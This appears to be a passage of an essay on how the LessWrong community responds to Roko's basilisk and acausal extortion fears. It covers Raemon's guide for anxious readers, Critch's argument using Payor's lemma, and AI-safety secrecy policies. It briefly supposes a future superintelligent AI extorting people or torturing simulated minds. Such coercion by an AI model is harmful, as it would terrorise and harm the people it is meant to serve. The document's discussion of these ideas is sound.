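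Other members used to answer these newcomers with rebuttals, but the newcomers often replied by asking about a special case the rebuttal had not covered. Raemon came to think that many of them were caught in a loop where studying the threat made them more anxious, so no explanation would ever be thorough enough. The guide briefly explains why they shouldn't worry, then recommends sleep, exercise, therapy and time with friends. It also includes a script for asking a friend to take the problem seriously for one or two conversations.

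Raemon guesses that depression or anxiety needing medical attention plays a part in more than 30% of cases of worry that last over a month. Raemon acknowledges in the guide that little is known about such cases, and has never seen a very worried person stop worrying. But Raemon knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade (bargains between agents who cannot communicate) seriously and live ordinary lives without fear of it.

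One of the guide's arguments is that if acausal trade is risky, thinking about it is dangerous, and if it isn't, worrying is a waste of time. This leaves out a possibility Raemon lists earlier, that the threat is real and a person could take practical steps against it. Someone who believed that would have good reason to keep thinking about it. So the reassurance depends on the familiar objection that nobody can model a future AI well enough for such a threat to work, something Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain to attempt.

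In 2010 Yudkowsky used similar reasoning, that thinking about the subject in detail was dangerous, to stop everyone from discussing it. Raemon offers the reasoning as advice. He compares the urge to solve the problem to wanting to text a former partner at two in the morning, which is probably a good idea only once the urge has faded. Readers who disagreed could say so underneath, and one complained that telling people to move on is not an argument and would make a frightened person indignant.

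Raemon thinks AI is at least moderately likely to kill everyone this century, and that people should absorb that possibility and then decide what to do. But Raemon conceded in the discussion that the arguments for AI catastrophe and for acausal extortion probably look about equally bewildering to many people at first. A newcomer who is told to study the first argument carefully, but to respond to the second by taking a walk and getting some fresh air, has to trust the forum's judgement or learn enough to check it.

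The guide is not an agreed policy. At one point its score from other members was so low that Raemon wondered whether to send new users to it. But open discussion has continued. In January 2026 members were still commenting on a question about whether there are very strong arguments that acausal extortion fails. The dissenting post of April 2026, which argues that the basilisk may work on humans, received a score of −8 and stayed on the site. Members now respond to such a post by voting it down and explaining what is wrong with it, which they could not do under the ban.

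### Critch's case that there is little to hide

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that acausal trade contains no powerful information hazards that survive clear and careful reasoning. If he is right, a ban like Yudkowsky's protects nobody. Critch mentions stories about the basilisk only in passing and does not discuss the ban, so a reader can only infer that he was responding to the episode. He says he was concerned because several people had told him that thinking about acausal trade had harmed the mental health of people they knew. He blames the way writers present the subject, especially their focus on the worst possible bargains.

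Stories about acausal trade usually involve simulation. One civilisation simulates another, which is simulating the first, and so on without end. Critch replies that agents can reach agreement far more cheaply by reasoning about one another. He points to Payor's lemma, a short result in logic. Suppose that two agents follow a rule under which both cooperate if they can prove the statement "if it is provable that we cooperate, then we cooperate". Call this statement S. The lemma shows that they will cooperate:

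1. If they cooperate, S is true, because its second half is true.
2. Anyone with a proof that they cooperate can therefore turn it into a proof of S.
3. Under their rule, a proof of S makes them cooperate.
4. From steps 2 and 3, if it is provable that they cooperate, then they cooperate. This is S itself, so they have now proved S.
5. Their rule applies, and they cooperate.

Neither agent has to simulate the other, and the reasoning ends after a few lines. But the lemma applies to agents who have already adopted a cooperative rule, and it does not rule out threats from other agents.

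Critch plays down threats by arguing that a civilisation would be dealing with a whole society of distant civilisations rather than a single blackmailer, and would do best to offer what most of them value. The civilisations could also agree on norms and refuse to trade with those who break them. He expects one common norm to be respect for boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home or visiting their planet. He doesn't argue for this in detail, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms.

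A reviewer on LessWrong agreed that acausal trade would depend more on abstract reasoning than on literal simulation, but found little mathematics behind the claim about boundaries. The reviewer also doubted that proofs are the right model, because searching for them is impractical and nobody knows how to extend the results far beyond simple versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The reviewer then suggested that humanity might not be advanced enough to belong to such a society, or that its treatment of animals might already have marked it as a defector whom others may mistreat. A nervous reader could take that last possibility for a new basilisk. Yudkowsky objected to public rebuttals because they might prompt somebody to improve the threat, and here a rebuttal did prompt the reviewer to speculate about a new one.

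Critch's argument is also hard to reconcile with Raemon's guide, which quotes it at length. Raemon tells readers that they are safe because they cannot simulate a superintelligence, but Critch says that agents do not need simulations. A reader who had been thinking about such threats for about ten months noticed this and said it made Critch's account "a bit more scary". The reader need not have been alarmed, since nobody can prove what an AI will do without knowing how it works, but the comment shows that an explanation meant to calm people can frighten them.

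### Policies on technology and suffering

According to the community explainer *What are information hazards?*, the term "information hazard" mostly comes up in connection with large-scale risks, including those from dangerous technology. People in the community today seldom use it to mean anything like the basilisk.

The best-known secrecy policies in AI safety are meant to withhold research that might help others build dangerous AI. In 2018 MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, partly because some results might help others build such AI sooner. In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company, published a policy that classifies its projects as public, private or secret for a similar reason. Any link between these policies and the Roko's Basilisk episode is a weak inference, because concern about dangerous knowledge is older than the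 episode. In a 2009 draft, Bostrom had already pointed out that the genomes of several deadly viruses were publicly available, and he cited the physicist Leo Szilard as someone who had seen the danger of some scientific knowledge as early as 1933.

MIRI's policy conflicted with one lesson people drew from the episode, that a ban silences those best able to correct errors. Taylor remembered a rule from her time there that stopped researchers from asking one another what they were working on, which has the same effect. MIRI had a better reason for secrecy than LessWrong had in 2010, because working AI methods can do harm whether or not anyone believes in them, but its secrecy had some of the same drawbacks.

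Guidelines on writing about extreme future suffering are closer to Roko's subject. By the end of 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity that worked to prevent such suffering, had drawn them up with Nick Beckstead of the funder Open Philanthropy. They encourage balanced and considerate discussion of very bad futures, which would include one where an AI tortures simulated people. This overlap is the main reason to suspect a connection with the episode, but a charity whose purpose is to warn people about terrible suffering would need to think about its tone anyway.

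### Rebutting such ideas or keeping them private

The argument about how to handle the next frightening idea has continued since the ban ended. In 2015 one of Yudkowsky's defenders said that people who work on safety should be cautious even to excess. The defender claimed that German nuclear power stations train their office staff not to cut themselves on paper, which seems absurd to outsiders but maintains a culture of safety. The defender also compared dangerous ideas to computer code, which careful programmers protect even against faults that nobody has found. An opponent replied that programmers who want to know whether code is safe have many experts examine it, and that code kept secret is more likely to contain mistakes. The defender answered that nobody is obliged to run the code.

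That answer is persuasive only if nothing depends on the idea, but Roko was pointing to a possible flaw in a plan for a superintelligent AI. A commenter on Raemon's guide raised the related concern that ignorance may protect people from acausal threats now but may no longer do so once superintelligent AI exists, so somebody should be working on the problem. The commenter would mention this only to people likely to make progress on it.

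People who favour open rebuttal accept that some readers will meet a disturbing idea they would otherwise have missed, and that a published refutation might help someone fix the flaws in the threat. Those who favour silence accept that frightened people will get less help and outsiders' mistakes will go uncorrected. They also have to ask for more trust than many members gave Yudkowsky in 2010.

How these costs compare depends largely on how a person treats tiny chances of enormous harm. Suppose that each year a public rebuttal spares ten people a month of serious anxiety each, but has a one-in-a-million chance of helping someone make the threat work. Silence is then better only if a working threat would do more harm than ten million months of anxiety. Roko's imagined hell could easily exceed that, so someone who takes the calculation literally will choose silence. But silence also carries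 a tiny chance of enormous harm, because it might hide a fatal flaw in an AI design, and nobody has a sound way to estimate either chance. The anxiety is the only one of these harms that anyone has observed, and preventing it favours rebuttal.

Some people would choose a middle course. A commenter in 2015 noted that scientists rarely hide dangerous knowledge but often put it on page 425 of the third volume of a textbook, in language only a trained reader can follow. Work on acausal threats could similarly appear as technical decision theory, without stories about torture, with a short answer in plain language available to anyone already frightened. Most of the public still couldn't follow the papers, but specialists could find mistakes in them.

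After Slate published its article on Roko's basilisk, LessWrong could no longer contain the idea by keeping silent about it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the community would handle a similar idea better now. There has been no second scandal on the same scale, but that may be because nobody has posted anything comparable, or because moderators have learned to remove such posts without outsiders noticing.
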